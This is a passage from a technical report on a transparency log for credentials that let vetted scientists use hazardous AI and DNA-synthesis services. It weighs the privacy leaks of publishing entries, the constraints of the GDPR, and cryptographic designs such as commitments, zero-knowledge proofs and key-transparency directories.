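They had renewed successfully before that, though, and an impostor could do the same. Short validity periods help against an impostor only if each renewal includes a check he might fail. Fully vetting 5,000 scientists every 90 days would mean about 20,000 reviews a year. At an hour each, that would take roughly eleven full-time reviewers.

A lighter arrangement would keep the full review annual but have the sponsor institution confirm every 90 days that the scientist still works there and still needs access. The institution would check its own staff list, and the credential would lapse if it did not reply. If a credential for an invented postdoc went undetected in the first week, it would then last at most 90 days before somebody had to vouch for him by name.

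## What would a public log reveal about scientists and hazardous work?

A virologist must be able to read the log to spot a false credential, but a fully public log also lets everyone else read the genuine ones. Its readers might include thieves looking for pathogens, campaigners against virus research, rival laboratories and foreign intelligence services. The measured evidence comes from website certificates, and the figures for researcher credentials are calculated. Existing registers of scientists show what other schemes publish, and European data-protection law governs what a new one may publish.

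### What each field gives away

The plain entry described earlier, with nothing hidden, would tell a stranger a good deal.

| Part of the entry | What a stranger learns | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and ORCID record | Who has access, and through ORCID her papers and past employers | Anyone choosing whom to impersonate, bribe or threaten |
| Sponsor institution | Where the work probably takes place | Thieves and campaigners |
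| Scope | What kind of hazard she works with | Thieves, campaigners and rivals |
| Date of issue | Roughly when a project starts | Rivals, and fraudsters who want to contact a new holder |
| Renewal or change | Whether the project continues, and in what direction | Rivals and intelligence services |
| Revocation | That her access ended early | Employers and journalists |
| Fingerprint of her key | Which other entries belong to the same device | Anyone building a profile of her |

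Listing the name alone does very little harm to a professor who has published on influenza for twenty years. It does more harm to a technician or doctoral student, because the log may be the first public record that connects them with restricted tools. For both, the entry also reveals something a publication list doesn't, that the person's phone now gives access to a service worth stealing.

Scope is the most awkward field to publish, because a precise scope helps a biosafety officer see that a permission is too wide but also tells outsiders more about the holder's work. If a biotech company with no announced interest in toxins receives six credentials for toxin design in one month, competitors can guess that it is planning a new product, and a thief can guess what might be in its freezers.

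Revocations are easy to misread because the vetting body may revoke a credential when a virologist loses her phone, changes jobs or breaks the rules. If it publishes the reason only in the harmless cases, readers will assume the other revocations were for misconduct. It could instead record every revocation in the same way and publish yearly totals for fraud and misconduct. That would protect reputations, but outsiders couldn't tell which credentials were revoked for those reasons.

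If the log recorded applications when they arrived, it would also reveal refusals, because an application that isn't followed by a credential suggests that the reviewer refused it.

### Matching the log with other records

A public log can reveal which scientists do hazardous work even if it omits their names. Suppose it shows only a credential number, a scope and a date. On Tuesday a funder announces a grant for coronavirus vaccine design and names the scientist who won it. On Thursday the log gains a single entry for coronavirus protein design. Anyone who sees both can infer that the entry is probably hers.

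A press release, a job advertisement or a conference talk would work just as well for guessing which record belongs to a scientist. The guess may be wrong, which would link that scientist to someone else's record.

A reader who correctly guesses which researcher an entry belongs to can also follow her for years, because the credential number connects the original credential to its renewals, key changes and revocation. If the entry lists a second scope that the grant announcement did not mention, the reader learns about work she has never made public. *Credential Issuance Transparency* explicitly aims to prevent anyone from telling whether two log entries concern the same user. The plain researcher log deliberately allows this, because monitors need the connection to notice a suspicious change of scope or key.

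### Fourteen entries a day

In the earlier example, about 14 new credentials appear in the log each day, so someone who knows only the day a scientist's credential appeared has about a 1 in 14 chance of picking the right entry. If the log published once a week, in batches of about 96, the chance would fall to about 1 in 96.

However, readers usually know more than the date. The table gives the average number of new credentials that would match what a reader knows, assuming that credentials arrive evenly over time and that 400 institutions each sponsor the same number.

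| What the reader can match | In one day | In one week | In four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 14 | 96 | 385 |
| Date, and a scope that 5% of credentials have | 0.7 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Date and institution | 0.03 | 0.24 | 1 |

If the credentials arrive independently, the chance that a scientist's entry has no other match to hide behind is about

e^(−m)

where m is the number in the table. For the 5% scope, this is about 50% with daily publication and less than 1% with weekly batches, which is a real improvement. For the institution, it is 97% with daily publication and still 79% with weekly batches. Even four-week batches would leave 38% of scientists alone with their institution's name.

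Weekly batches therefore protect individuals well only if the entries leave out the institution, but a university needs that field to find its own people. The averages also overstate the protection for small organisations. A large university with 200 new credentials a year would have about four in each batch, while batching would give no protection to a start-up's two founders if they applied in different months.

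A batch also protects nobody if its entries keep their exact times. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for browsers. To report that a log has left out a certificate without revealing which site the user visited, a browser might give only the times of the log entries just before and after the missing one. But an investigator who suspects a particular site can visit it, read the time on its logging receipt and see whether it falls between those two times. Similarly, a colleague who notices that the virologist's credential arrived at 14:32 could look for an entry with that time. The log's software should give every entry in a batch the same time and put the entries in random order.

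The log also needs a rule for quiet weeks, such as the one between Christmas and New Year, when few reviewers will be working. A batch of five entries hides very little, so the log could hold a small batch until it had at least 50, though this would mean a longer wait.

Weekly publication delays an entry by three and a half days on average and seven at most. Providers demand an inclusion proof, which an impostor can't obtain until the batch appears, so the delay need not let him use a credential before it is publicly logged. The delay mostly inconveniences honest scientists, who could wait up to 12 days if there is also a five-day activation delay.

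Rare events, such as revocations, are the hardest to hide in a batch. If the vetting body revoked 100 credentials a year, a weekly batch would contain about two revocations, and anyone who knew that a virologist had suddenly left her university could probably identify hers. Providers can't wait a week to learn of a revocation, but they can get that information from the status list at once, while the log entry waits for the next batch. Until that batch is published, nobody could use the log to check whether the vetting body had given every provider the same status for the credential.

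### What certificate logs have given away

Certificate logs publish the names of websites, including the names of machines that many organisations never meant to advertise. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, extracted the names from every certificate in the logs as of April 26, 2018. The first part of a name often reveals what a machine does. They counted 253,000 names that began with "remote", 249,000 with "test" and 158,000 with "admin". Other names included the software, such as Citrix or ownCloud, from which an attacker can learn which weaknesses to try.

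The same researchers then used the logs to find machines that the logs did not list. They combined the most common first parts of the logged names with known domains to produce 210.7 million candidate names, and about 80.3 million of these got a reply. Some servers reply to any name, so the team repeated the test with random names and subtracted the 61.5 million replies. This left 18.8 million new names, only 1.1 million of which were in a large existing database. Patterns in a researcher log could support similar guesses. For example, three credentials for the same group of viruses at one institute would suggest that it keeps samples of them, even though no entry mentions samples.

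To find out who was reading the logs, Scheitle and colleagues set up a honeypot, a decoy that records its visitors. They created 11 web addresses, each with 12 random characters so that nobody could guess it, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. They recorded the traffic from April 12 to May 15, 2018. The first lookup of each address came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after its certificate entered the log. For nine of the 11, someone tried to open the site within roughly one to two hours. One visitor tested 30 different ports, the numbered connection points through which a computer offers services, and the researchers thought its intent was probably malicious.

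Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, in *Uninvited Guests*, ran a much larger version from November 3, 2021 to January 12, 2022. Their system obtained 4,657 certificates for unguessable names. Some names contained a famous brand, some contained a term that suggests a vulnerable system (such as "wp-admin" or "sql"), and the rest contained a fruit, vegetable or colour for comparison. The sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 internet addresses. On average, a site's first request came 5.9 minutes after its certificate, and in the quickest cases it came after 12 seconds.

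Most of those addresses visited only names that contained a brand, probably because they belonged to companies that hunt for fraudulent sites. The log's readers were therefore already filtering it by content. Many of these readers were harmless or useful, but Kondracki and colleagues also identified 105 groups of related requests meant to steal data, exploit weaknesses or identify the software for a later attack. Fewer than 2% of the addresses were also used by ordinary scanners, which try internet addresses in bulk, so the logs had attracted largely different visitors.

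These experiments measured programs contacting computers, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment with people. But contacting people would be easy to automate. A program that reads the log could look up a new holder's university email address and send her a message within minutes, when she would be expecting mail from the vetting body. Notices about how to object to a credential she did not request would also be easy to imitate, so the genuine ones should never require her to log in through a link.

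Concern about exposure can also lead organizations to avoid the public log. Scheitle and colleagues mention that Symantec ran a special log, Deneb, to keep parts of its customers' domain names hidden. Eskandarian and colleagues explain that companies can avoid logging by running a private certificate authority, since browsers do not require receipts for authorities that the user has installed manually. They consider this a poor solution because anyone who breaks into the private authority may be able to eavesdrop on the whole company. Similarly, a pharmaceutical firm that disliked a public researcher log might negotiate access directly with one AI company, and its credentials would then not appear in the log.

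### Schemes that publish names and schemes that withhold them

Britain already publishes the names of some vetted researchers. People need official accreditation to study certain government data, such as linked tax or health records. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* offer two downloadable lists. One names the accredited researchers and was up to date on July 7, 2026. The other gives each project's name and number, its researchers, the protected data they use, the secure facility where they use it and the date of accreditation.

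*Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for people who want to use Scottish public data, describes publication as a condition of taking part under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Organisations that process the data must also agree to appear on a public register, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*. The scheme's official code of practice (UK Statistics Authority, 2018) gives its purpose as "clarity and transparency" about the use of these powers, and the registers presumably serve the same purpose. Most of the people the data describe were never asked, and a register at least lets them see who is using the data.

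The US National Institutes of Health follows a similar practice for controlled genomic data. Its dbGaP database lists the investigators approved to use each dataset, with their institutions and a summary of the planned research.

American law takes the opposite approach to dangerous pathogens. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, federal agencies answering a freedom-of-information request may not release Federal Select Agent Program registration records that identify a registered person or location, or that show which agent a particular registrant holds. A thief could use a complete list to choose which buildings to target. Scientists can still publish papers about their work, so the law does not make every laboratory secret.

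The two traditions seem to differ because publication helps an attacker in one case but not the other. Knowing which laboratory holds a pathogen would help someone steal it, but knowing that an economist is allowed to study tax records would not, because the records stay in a secure facility. Researcher credentials fall somewhere between. Everyone knows which company runs an AI model, so the log would not reveal its location, but it would reveal whose phone can unlock it. The British approach seems reasonable for low-risk tools, but the American one is safer when a credential's scope implies that dangerous material is present.

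Unlike a transparency log, the British register is also an ordinary spreadsheet. This matters for the law because the Authority can correct a misspelt name or remove a researcher who has left. Somebody may have kept an old copy, but the official version no longer contains the mistake.

### Permanent entries and the right to erasure

A permanent public record is in tension with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 5 requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. Article 17 lets them have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when it is no longer needed for its original purpose. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal obligations, tasks in the public interest and legal claims, so a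 person who committed fraud could not automatically have the evidence removed.

The most relevant official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines appeared in draft in April 2025 and in final form on July 7, 2026. They concern ledgers that many parties maintain together. A researcher log with one operator is different, and parts of the guidance do not apply to a ledger that a single organisation runs for itself. But the log would also be permanent, which is the EDPB's main concern. If the log covered European scientists, the GDPR would apply to it whether or not the guidelines did.

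The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply with the law, even when an organisation has built a record from which it cannot delete anything. An organisation that keeps personal data for the life of the ledger has to show that doing so is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 25, personal data should also not become accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the person's intervention, but a public log more or less makes it accessible in this way.

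Supporters of a log with readable names can point to the EDPB, which accepts that identifiable data may sometimes stay public for a ledger's whole life if the purpose justifies it and a formal assessment finds that the organisation has dealt with the risks. Exposing impostors is a serious purpose. But the people who could recognise an impostor are mainly the scientist being impersonated, her institution and the overseer, so it would be difficult to show that everyone else needs her name.

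Consent would not be a reliable basis either. Under the GDPR, a person must be able to refuse consent without being penalised, and a scientist who needs the credential to do her job has little freedom to refuse. If she later withdrew her consent, the vetting body would have to delete or anonymise her data. A statute like Britain's would be a more reliable basis, though the EDPB expects any law that limits people's rights to be proportionate and strictly defined.

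Corrections cause less trouble. The EDPB says that adding a later entry that cancels an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to correction, even though the earlier one remains visible. A log could easily do this for a wrong expiry date. A cancelling entry would work less well for a false revocation that had already damaged somebody's reputation.

The EDPB warns that if nobody has planned for deletion, complying may require deleting the whole blockchain. Some lawyers and academics think the guidance asks too much. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected during the consultation that the draft did not reflect how these systems operate, since permanence is one of their basic properties. Deleting everything would be more practical for a researcher log. The operator could start a new tree each year, much as web certificate logs divide their entries by date, and delete each tree after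 a fixed period. But it could not recall other people's copies, which would be easy to keep because a decade of entries would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Does a hash count as personal data?

The GDPR still applies to an entry after it is encrypted. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and points out that a ledger kept forever will outlast the encryption. It also treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the hash is computed with a secret key or a long random value (a salt) that the organisation keeps elsewhere. Without such a secret, the protection is weaker because outsiders can hash likely names until one matches.

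Suppose the log holds a salted hash of a virologist's details, while the vetting body keeps the details and the salt itself. If she leaves research and asks for erasure, the vetting body can destroy both. The hash stays in the log and the tree still passes every check, but the EDPB accepts that nobody should then be able to connect the hash with her if the method was sound and the salt never leaked. It is more confident about a well-designed cryptographic commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it and is useless once the value and its secret are deleted.

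The EDPB's practical advice is not entirely consistent. It recommends a keyed hash or a commitment when personal data must go on the ledger, but elsewhere it advises against recording hashed data there because erasure requests are so difficult to grant. A commitment whose secret the vetting body can delete fits both passages best.

The answer may also depend on who is reading the log. On September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for every recipient (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. A blinded entry would be personal data for the vetting body, which has the file, but perhaps not for a stranger who sees only random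 characters. If the entry also shows a date and an unusual scope, the stranger may be able to identify the virologist, and the entry would then be personal data for the stranger too.

The law could still change. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in line with the court's ruling, and the National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed marked unease about the proposal in February 2026. A log designed now would be safer if it followed the stricter reading, because its first entries will remain whichever definition prevails.

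Erasure also limits auditing. Once the vetting body destroys the virologist's file and salt, an overseer can no longer tell whose credential the entry recorded or check whether the reviewer followed the rules. A corrupt employee could use privacy as a pretext for destroying a rogue credential's file. The vetting body should therefore set a retention period in advance, long enough for misuse to come to light, and require the overseer's agreement for any earlier deletion.

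## Can the log hide names and still expose rogue credentials?

Cryptographers have built several systems that keep some of a log's contents private while letting people check it, mostly for digital identity wallets and encrypted messaging apps. Nobody appears to have tried them with vetted scientists' credentials, so the figures for researchers below are calculations.

### Why a hashed name is easy to guess

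Publishing only the SHA-256 hash of a name gives little protection, because outsiders can hash likely names until one matches. A campaigner could hash every name on the staff list on a university's website.

Hashing an ORCID number would be no safer, because ORCID numbers are public. *Credential Issuance Transparency* cites a speed of more than 3 million SHA-256 hashes a second on consumer hardware. If there were 10 million candidates, a home computer could hash them all in about 3.3 seconds and then match every log entry to its ORCID number. Eskandarian and colleagues reject hashed domain names for the same reason.

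A commitment resists guessing much better. As Fasllija explains, the committer combines a value with some randomness and publishes the result, and can later reveal the value and the randomness so that anyone can repeat the calculation and check her claim. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that the published result doesn't give away the value, and binding, meaning that she can't later claim to have committed to something else. If the randomness is 32 secret bytes, a stranger who guesses the right name still can't confirm it.

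But secret randomness also hides a rogue entry from its victim. If a corrupt employee issues a credential in the virologist's name, he won't send her the random bytes, and without them she can't recognise the entry. If the log publishes the bytes, she can test the entry against her name, but so can everyone else. The log therefore needs some other secret that the virologist knows and strangers don't.

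### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A provider has to check that a hidden entry belongs to the scientist who presents it. She could reveal her secret, but the provider could then find all her other entries. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It lets her prove, for example, that she knows a number with a particular hash, without revealing the number.

Software translates the statement into many small equations, called constraints. The virologist's device finds numbers, including her secret, that satisfy all of them and produces a short proof that it knows them. The provider's software checks the proof using only the public values. Someone who doesn't know the secret has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

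### The entry in Credential Issuance Transparency

*Credential Issuance Transparency* combines public random bytes, a secret identifier and a zero-knowledge proof. Each log entry has three parts:

(n, C(n, userId), H(x))

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| n | A nonce, which is a fresh random number for each entry | Everyone |
| userId | The scientist's secret identifier | The scientist and the vetting body |
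| C(n, userId) | A commitment to the identifier | Everyone |
| x | The credential | The scientist, the vetting body and providers that have seen it |
| H(x) | The hash of the credential | Everyone |

The prototype computes C as SHA-256(n ‖ userId). It also gives the scientist a different pseudonym at each provider,

P(s, userId) = SHA-256(s ‖ userId)

where s is the provider's public identifier. Two providers can't tell from the pseudonyms alone that they have the same customer.

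### Issuing, showing and discovering a credential

To issue a credential, the vetting body creates x from the virologist's userId and picks a random n. It signs the three-part entry and sends it to the log, which appends the entry and returns a signed proof that it has done so. The virologist receives the credential, the entry and the proof. She can recalculate both hashes to check the entry.

She then applies to a provider for access:

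1. The provider asks her to prove her identity.
2. Her wallet sends x, the log entry and the proof that the entry is in the log.
3. The provider's software checks the vetting body's signature and obtains her pseudonym, p = P(s, userId).
4. The software checks the log proof, fetching a consistency proof if it needs one. It also hashes x and compares the result with the H(x) in the entry.
5. Her wallet sends a zero-knowledge proof that a single hidden userId satisfies both c = C(n, userId) and p = P(s, userId), where c is the commitment in the entry.
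6. The software checks this proof against n, s, c and p, all of which it already has.

The zero-knowledge proof stops a corrupt employee from logging a commitment to random bytes. Without the proof, he could give an impostor a credential that produces the virologist's pseudonym, and her tests would never match the entry. The provider learns her pseudonym, the credential's contents and its log entry, but not her userId, so it can't calculate her pseudonym at another provider.

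To discover rogue credentials, her wallet regularly downloads the new entries. For each one, it combines the published n with her userId and compares the result with the commitment. If they match, the entry concerns her, and the wallet checks whether it holds a credential whose hash equals H(x). If it doesn't, the vetting body has issued a credential under her identity to somebody else. She can then object, but she has to ask the vetting body what the credential permits and whose phone holds it, because the entry reveals neither.

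### How fast it runs

Each entry in the prototype holds three 32-byte values, or 96 bytes in total. *Credential Issuance Transparency* compares this with the web's logs, which grew by 7,778,870 records a day in one earlier study, at an average of 5.93 kilobytes each. At that rate, an ordinary log grows by 43.99 gigabytes a day, while a blinded one would grow by 746 megabytes. A home computer testing 3 million hashes a second could check a day's entries in under three seconds. These are estimates based on other people's measurements, since nobody has run the blinded log at that volume.

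The proof times, by contrast, are measurements from an office laptop with an Intel i7-8550U processor.

| | MiMC | SHA-256 | SHA3-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 1,322 | 170,157 | 235,032 |
| Generating the system's keys, once | 0.176 s | 39.134 s | 58.189 s |
| Generating a proof | 0.028 s | 1.444 s | 2.515 s |
| Verifying a proof | 0.001 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

MiMC is a hash function designed to need few constraints, so its proofs are about 50 times faster to generate than SHA-256's, though the SHA functions are much more widely used. A wallet can prepare its proof for each provider in advance, so even a proof time of 2.5 seconds would seldom bother anyone. The evaluation doesn't include phones, which might be slower than the laptop.

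The proofs depend on a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that creates the keys for making and checking them. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs. An impostor could then use an entry that commits to the wrong identifier, and the real scientist would never find it. The proposal assumes an honest setup and suggests dividing the work among several parties. Rosenberg, White and colleagues report in *zk-creds* that such shared setups have involved hundreds of people and secured billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. They add that users' secrets stay hidden even if every participant in the setup is malicious. A bad setup could therefore let rogue credentials go undetected, but it would not compromise honest users' privacy.

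Speed is hardly a concern for researchers. A log with 10,000 entries a year would grow by less than a megabyte, and a laptop could test a year's entries in a few milliseconds.

### The identifier has to be long and secret

Because n is public, an entry is private only if nobody can guess its userId. If the vetting body used ORCID numbers as userIds, a stranger could take the n from one entry and try all the candidates in the same 3.3 seconds. Each entry has its own n, so he would have to repeat the search for each one, but 5,000 entries would take only about 4.6 hours. To look only for our virologist, he could test her number against all 5,000 entries in less than two milliseconds.

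A random 128-bit identifier would defeat this attack, since trying every possibility at the same speed would take more than 10²⁴ years. Each credential also has to contain a random value to make it unguessable. Otherwise, a stranger could hash likely combinations of name, scope and date and compare the results with H(x).

A random identifier helps the virologist only if she knows it. The design assumes that users know their own identifiers, which is reasonable for a national identity wallet that most people have, but she may never have applied for a researcher credential. If an impostor applies in her name, the vetting body creates a new userId and gives it to him. She has no identifier to check against the log, and the provider has no earlier pseudonym to compare with the new one. The design protects scientists who already hold a credential from a second one issued under the same identifier,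 but an impostor can avoid this protection by choosing someone who has never enrolled.

Her university could partly close this gap by giving every researcher a random identifier when they join, with the vetting body accepting only identifiers the university had confirmed. However, a university that reliably answers confirmation requests would need to do little more to countersign each credential, which would stop the impostor before he got one.

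The vetting body also keeps a list of every identifier. Anyone who copied it could test 5,000 identifiers against 5,000 entries in about eight seconds, by computing 25 million hashes. The log is permanent, so a theft ten years later would expose the old entries too, unless the vetting body had already deleted the identifiers. An overseer can legitimately use the same list to open the entries and match them with the case files.

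Blinding removes most of outsiders' ability to help detect rogue credentials. They can't notice that an influenza researcher's credential covers every class of pathogen, or that an unfamiliar institute has started to sponsor people. The overseer would therefore have to catch more of the problems, including invented scientists.

### Letting somebody else watch

Many scientists will never check the log themselves. They could give userId to a hired monitor to check entries for them, but the monitor could then also calculate their pseudonyms at every provider. *Credential Issuance Transparency* proposes logging C(n, H(userId)) instead. The virologist gives the monitor only H(userId), which works as a viewing key. The monitor can recognise her entries but can't recover userId or calculate a pseudonym. This makes setup and proof generation take 50% longer, so a SHA-256 proof would take about 2.2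 seconds on the same laptop.

A university could monitor the log for its staff, but the viewing key keeps working after someone leaves. If the virologist moves to a competitor, her old university can still see each new credential she receives. The university also can't find a credential issued to an invented postdoc, because it tests only the keys of people it employs.

The design can also split the log to reduce downloads. If the first p bits of every userId are public, the entries fall into 2^p groups, and each scientist reads only her own group. This might be useful at web volume, where 16 groups (p = 4) would cut a day's download from 746 megabytes to about 47. But there is no good reason to split a researcher log with only 96 new entries a week. Each group would get about six of them, so each scientist would have far fewer others to hide among. Her group would also stay the same at every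 renewal, which would help a stranger connect her entries.

### Two providers can compare entries

The virologist's pseudonyms differ between providers, but she shows each provider the same log entry. An AI company and a DNA-synthesis company could therefore compare entries and discover that they share a customer. *Credential Issuance Transparency* acknowledges this limit and notes that current European wallet implementations have it too. A possible solution is to replace H(x) with a commitment and prove in zero knowledge that a correct entry exists somewhere in the tree, without showing which one. The paper leaves this to future work.

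A simpler remedy would be to issue researchers a separate credential for each provider, with its own key, nonce and log entry. Five credentials per researcher would mean 25,000 new entries a year, or only 2.4 megabytes.

There may be good reason to let providers make the connection. If someone asks an AI model how to make a toxin more stable and then orders the matching DNA, the AI company and the DNA supplier might see a danger by comparing records that neither would see alone. But most comparisons would involve honest scientists, and some would reveal a firm's unpublished plans. The vetting body could keep the identifiers separate and help providers connect them only after a specific warning.

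### Key transparency in messaging apps

Messaging companies have already deployed blinded directories for a similar problem. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that users of encrypted apps implicitly trust the company to hand out the correct public keys. If the company gave Alice a false key for Bob, someone else could read her messages to him. Key transparency puts the key directory in a tree that outsiders can audit.

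The directory has to let people look up Bob's phone number without publishing a list of phone numbers. Many designs do this with a verifiable random function (VRF), which resembles a hash function with a secret key. Only the directory's operator can calculate the output for Bob's number:

y = VRF_k(phone number)

where k is the operator's secret key. The operator also supplies a proof that y is correct, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The value y determines where Bob's entry belongs in the tree. A stranger who wants to test 10 million phone numbers can't do so at home. He has to ask the operator about each one, and the operator can limit the number of requests.

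As in the design for the European wallet, fixed positions also let the operator prove that an entry doesn't exist. The virologist who never applied could look up her ORCID number and receive either a proof that it has no credential or a credential she doesn't recognise. She wouldn't need a secret identifier, but she would have to prove that the ORCID account was hers. Otherwise, anybody could check whether she held a credential.

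This design has two main weaknesses. First, the operator holds k and can test any name, so scientists have to trust it with their privacy, and if k leaked, strangers could guess names again. Second, providers would have to check that a credential is filed at the right scientist's position. Otherwise, a corrupt employee could file a credential in the virologist's name under an ORCID number that nobody owns. If the provider is supposed to see only a pseudonym, that check needs a zero-knowledge proof.

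Hicks describes another drawback of arranging entries by name. Lookups become efficient, but the proof that the operator has only added entries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. According to CyberInsider's *Signal adds auto key verification to detect encryption key tampering*, Signal's directory deals with this by combining a log tree that records every change with prefix trees that let the app search those records. Signal also uses a VRF to hide public identifiers from its outside auditors.

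Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare announced on August 11, 2026, that it had become one of those auditors. The other is the security company Trail of Bits. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* reports that Cloudflare checks whether each update is consistent with the earlier ones and signs it, without seeing phone numbers, usernames or public keys. Cloudflare has done the same for WhatsApp since September 2024. Messenger is a third deployment and uses the same software as WhatsApp, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025). CyberInsider reports that Messenger's directory already contains billions of keys and that an update adds hundreds of thousands more about every two minutes.

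These systems show that blinded directories work at a far larger scale than researchers would need. They are also further along than the formal standard, since the IETF's general description, McMillion's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), was still a draft in June. But users of the messaging apps have already installed the software that checks the directory, whereas a virologist who has never applied to a vetting scheme has no wallet to check it for her.

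### Entries that show the institution but not the scientist

Eskandarian and colleagues propose hiding only part of each entry. A company that wants a certificate for secret.example.com keeps "example.com" visible and replaces "secret" with a commitment. The log stores the pair

(D, C_d)

where D is the visible domain and C_d is a commitment to the hidden part, d, made with a random number, r. The certificate itself contains d and r, so a visitor's browser can check that it matches the entry. People who only read the log never see r and can't test guesses. The company knows how many certificates it has requested, and an extra one under its domain is a sign of fraud.

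A researcher log could show the university and hide the scientist in the same way. If the university had approved 13 credentials and found 14 in the log, it would know that something was wrong. If it had also kept the r for each credential it approved, it could identify the suspicious entry as the one it couldn't open. This would catch both an impostor and an invented postdoc. But every reader would see which institutions had credentials and when they got them, and at a small company that can be enough to identify the scientist.

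The web hasn't adopted this kind of redaction. Stradling and Messeri's *Domain Label Redaction*, a proposal to the IETF for certificate logs, expired in 2017 and has no formal standing.

Eskandarian and colleagues also use zero-knowledge proofs to let a browser report an omitted certificate privately. The browser proves that its receipt's time falls between those of two neighbouring log entries, without revealing the receipt or either entry. On a laptop with an Intel i5-2540M processor, the 333-kilobyte proof took about five seconds to generate and 2.3 seconds to verify. The investigator learns that the log has omitted something but not what, which makes the fault harder to trace. Researchers would have less need for such proofs if every receipt were an inclusion proof.

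### Credentials that exist only on the list

In Rosenberg and colleagues' design, the issuer has no signing key for a thief to steal. Each credential is a commitment to the holder's attributes and some private keys, and the issuer grants it by adding it to a public Merkle tree. An intruder could still add a false credential to the tree, but auditors could see it.

To use a credential, the holder proves in zero knowledge that one of the commitments in the tree is hers and that its attributes meet the provider's conditions. The provider needs only the root of the tree to check the proof. It learns, for example, that she is allowed to design influenza proteins, but not which entry is hers, so two providers can't link her visits. In the paper's test, a user proved that she was over 18 with a credential derived from a US passport. Creating the proof on a desktop computer with an Intel i9-11900KB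 processor took 143 milliseconds, or 602 if the computer had to recalculate the proof that the credential was in the tree. Verification took 5 milliseconds.

Each entry can also carry a zero-knowledge proof showing why the issuer accepted it. In the passport example, anyone can verify that the hidden attributes match data signed by the US government. A researcher log could require a similar proof that a recognised university had endorsed the holder, key and scope. Outsiders could then check that every entry had a valid endorsement without learning which university gave it. This private form of the countersignature would block any entry that an intruder added without the university's key.

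Victims could no longer use the log to discover fraudulent credentials. The randomness in each commitment is secret, so a virologist who has been impersonated can't recognise a credential in her name. The design is good at stopping entries that lack the right evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence is fraudulent.

Rosenberg and colleagues also have a way to catch people who copy a credential for others. Each time the holder uses it, her wallet sends a value of the form

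t = id + H(nonce) × F

where id identifies the credential, the nonce comes from the provider, and F is a secret value for one permitted use in that period. A single t reveals nothing because id and F are both unknown. If a copy spends the same use again, the provider gets a second equation with a different nonce and can solve for id. The vetting body can then revoke the credential. A borrower who stays within the permitted number of uses goes unnoticed.

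In this design, revocation means deleting the credential from the tree. A transparency log couldn't allow deletions, so it would need to keep a permanent history beside a separate tree of currently valid credentials. Holders would also need new proofs whenever that tree changed. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that asking the issuer for a new proof reveals which credential is about to be used, especially when few people use the system. A researcher scheme could avoid this by having every wallet download the whole tree.

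### Logs of credential use

A scientist might also want to know where her credential has been used. *Credential Transparency System*, by Chase, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, considers services that store and present credentials for their users, as a single sign-on service does. Their system records each presentation. If the service omits or alters a presentation to an honest provider, the user's device detects this when it later audits the record.

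This protects against misuse of the virologist's own credential. If the company that hosts her wallet used the credential without permission, she would see a visit she never made. But if the vetting body gave an impostor a separate credential on his own phone, her wallet host would have nothing to record.

A record of use is also much more sensitive than a record of issuance, since it could show each AI tool a researcher consulted and each DNA order she placed. The researcher should be its main reader. *Credential Issuance Transparency* mentions another scheme in which an auditor with the key to one user's encrypted record can read it without exposing anyone else's. An overseer could use something similar to investigate a suspect, though the power to open such records would need supervision.

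### Which designs let a university check its own people

| Design | What any reader sees | Who could recognise a rogue credential | What the sponsor institution can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credential Issuance Transparency* | Random-looking entries | A scientist who has her identifier, or her monitor | Staff who have given it their viewing keys |
| Key-transparency directory | Random-looking positions | Anyone allowed to look up the name | Real staff, if the operator permits it |
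| Redacted entries | The institution, but not the scientist | The institution | Every credential that names it |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Commitments and supporting proofs | Auditors, if the supporting proof is missing or invalid | Its endorsements, before issue |
| Chase and colleagues | No readable record of use | The user, if her wallet host misuses her credential | Nothing |

Only the redacted entries let a university find every credential that names it, including one for an invented postdoc, but they require showing the university's name to everyone. A small addition to Credential Issuance Transparency might avoid making the name public. This suggestion uses the design's existing parts, but nobody has tested it.

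Suppose the university and the vetting body share a long random number, z. Each credential that the university sponsors gets a second commitment in the log:

(n, C(n, userId), C(n, z), H(x))

The entry grows from 96 bytes to 128. Every morning, the university's software tests the new entries with z and finds those that name it as sponsor. It then asks the vetting body for the credentials behind them. The vetting body can't substitute a harmless credential, because its hash has to equal H(x). The university can compare the name with its staff list and send the scope to the biosafety officer, while everyone else sees only random-looking bytes. When the virologist moves to another employer, her new entries no longer match z, so her old university can't track her.

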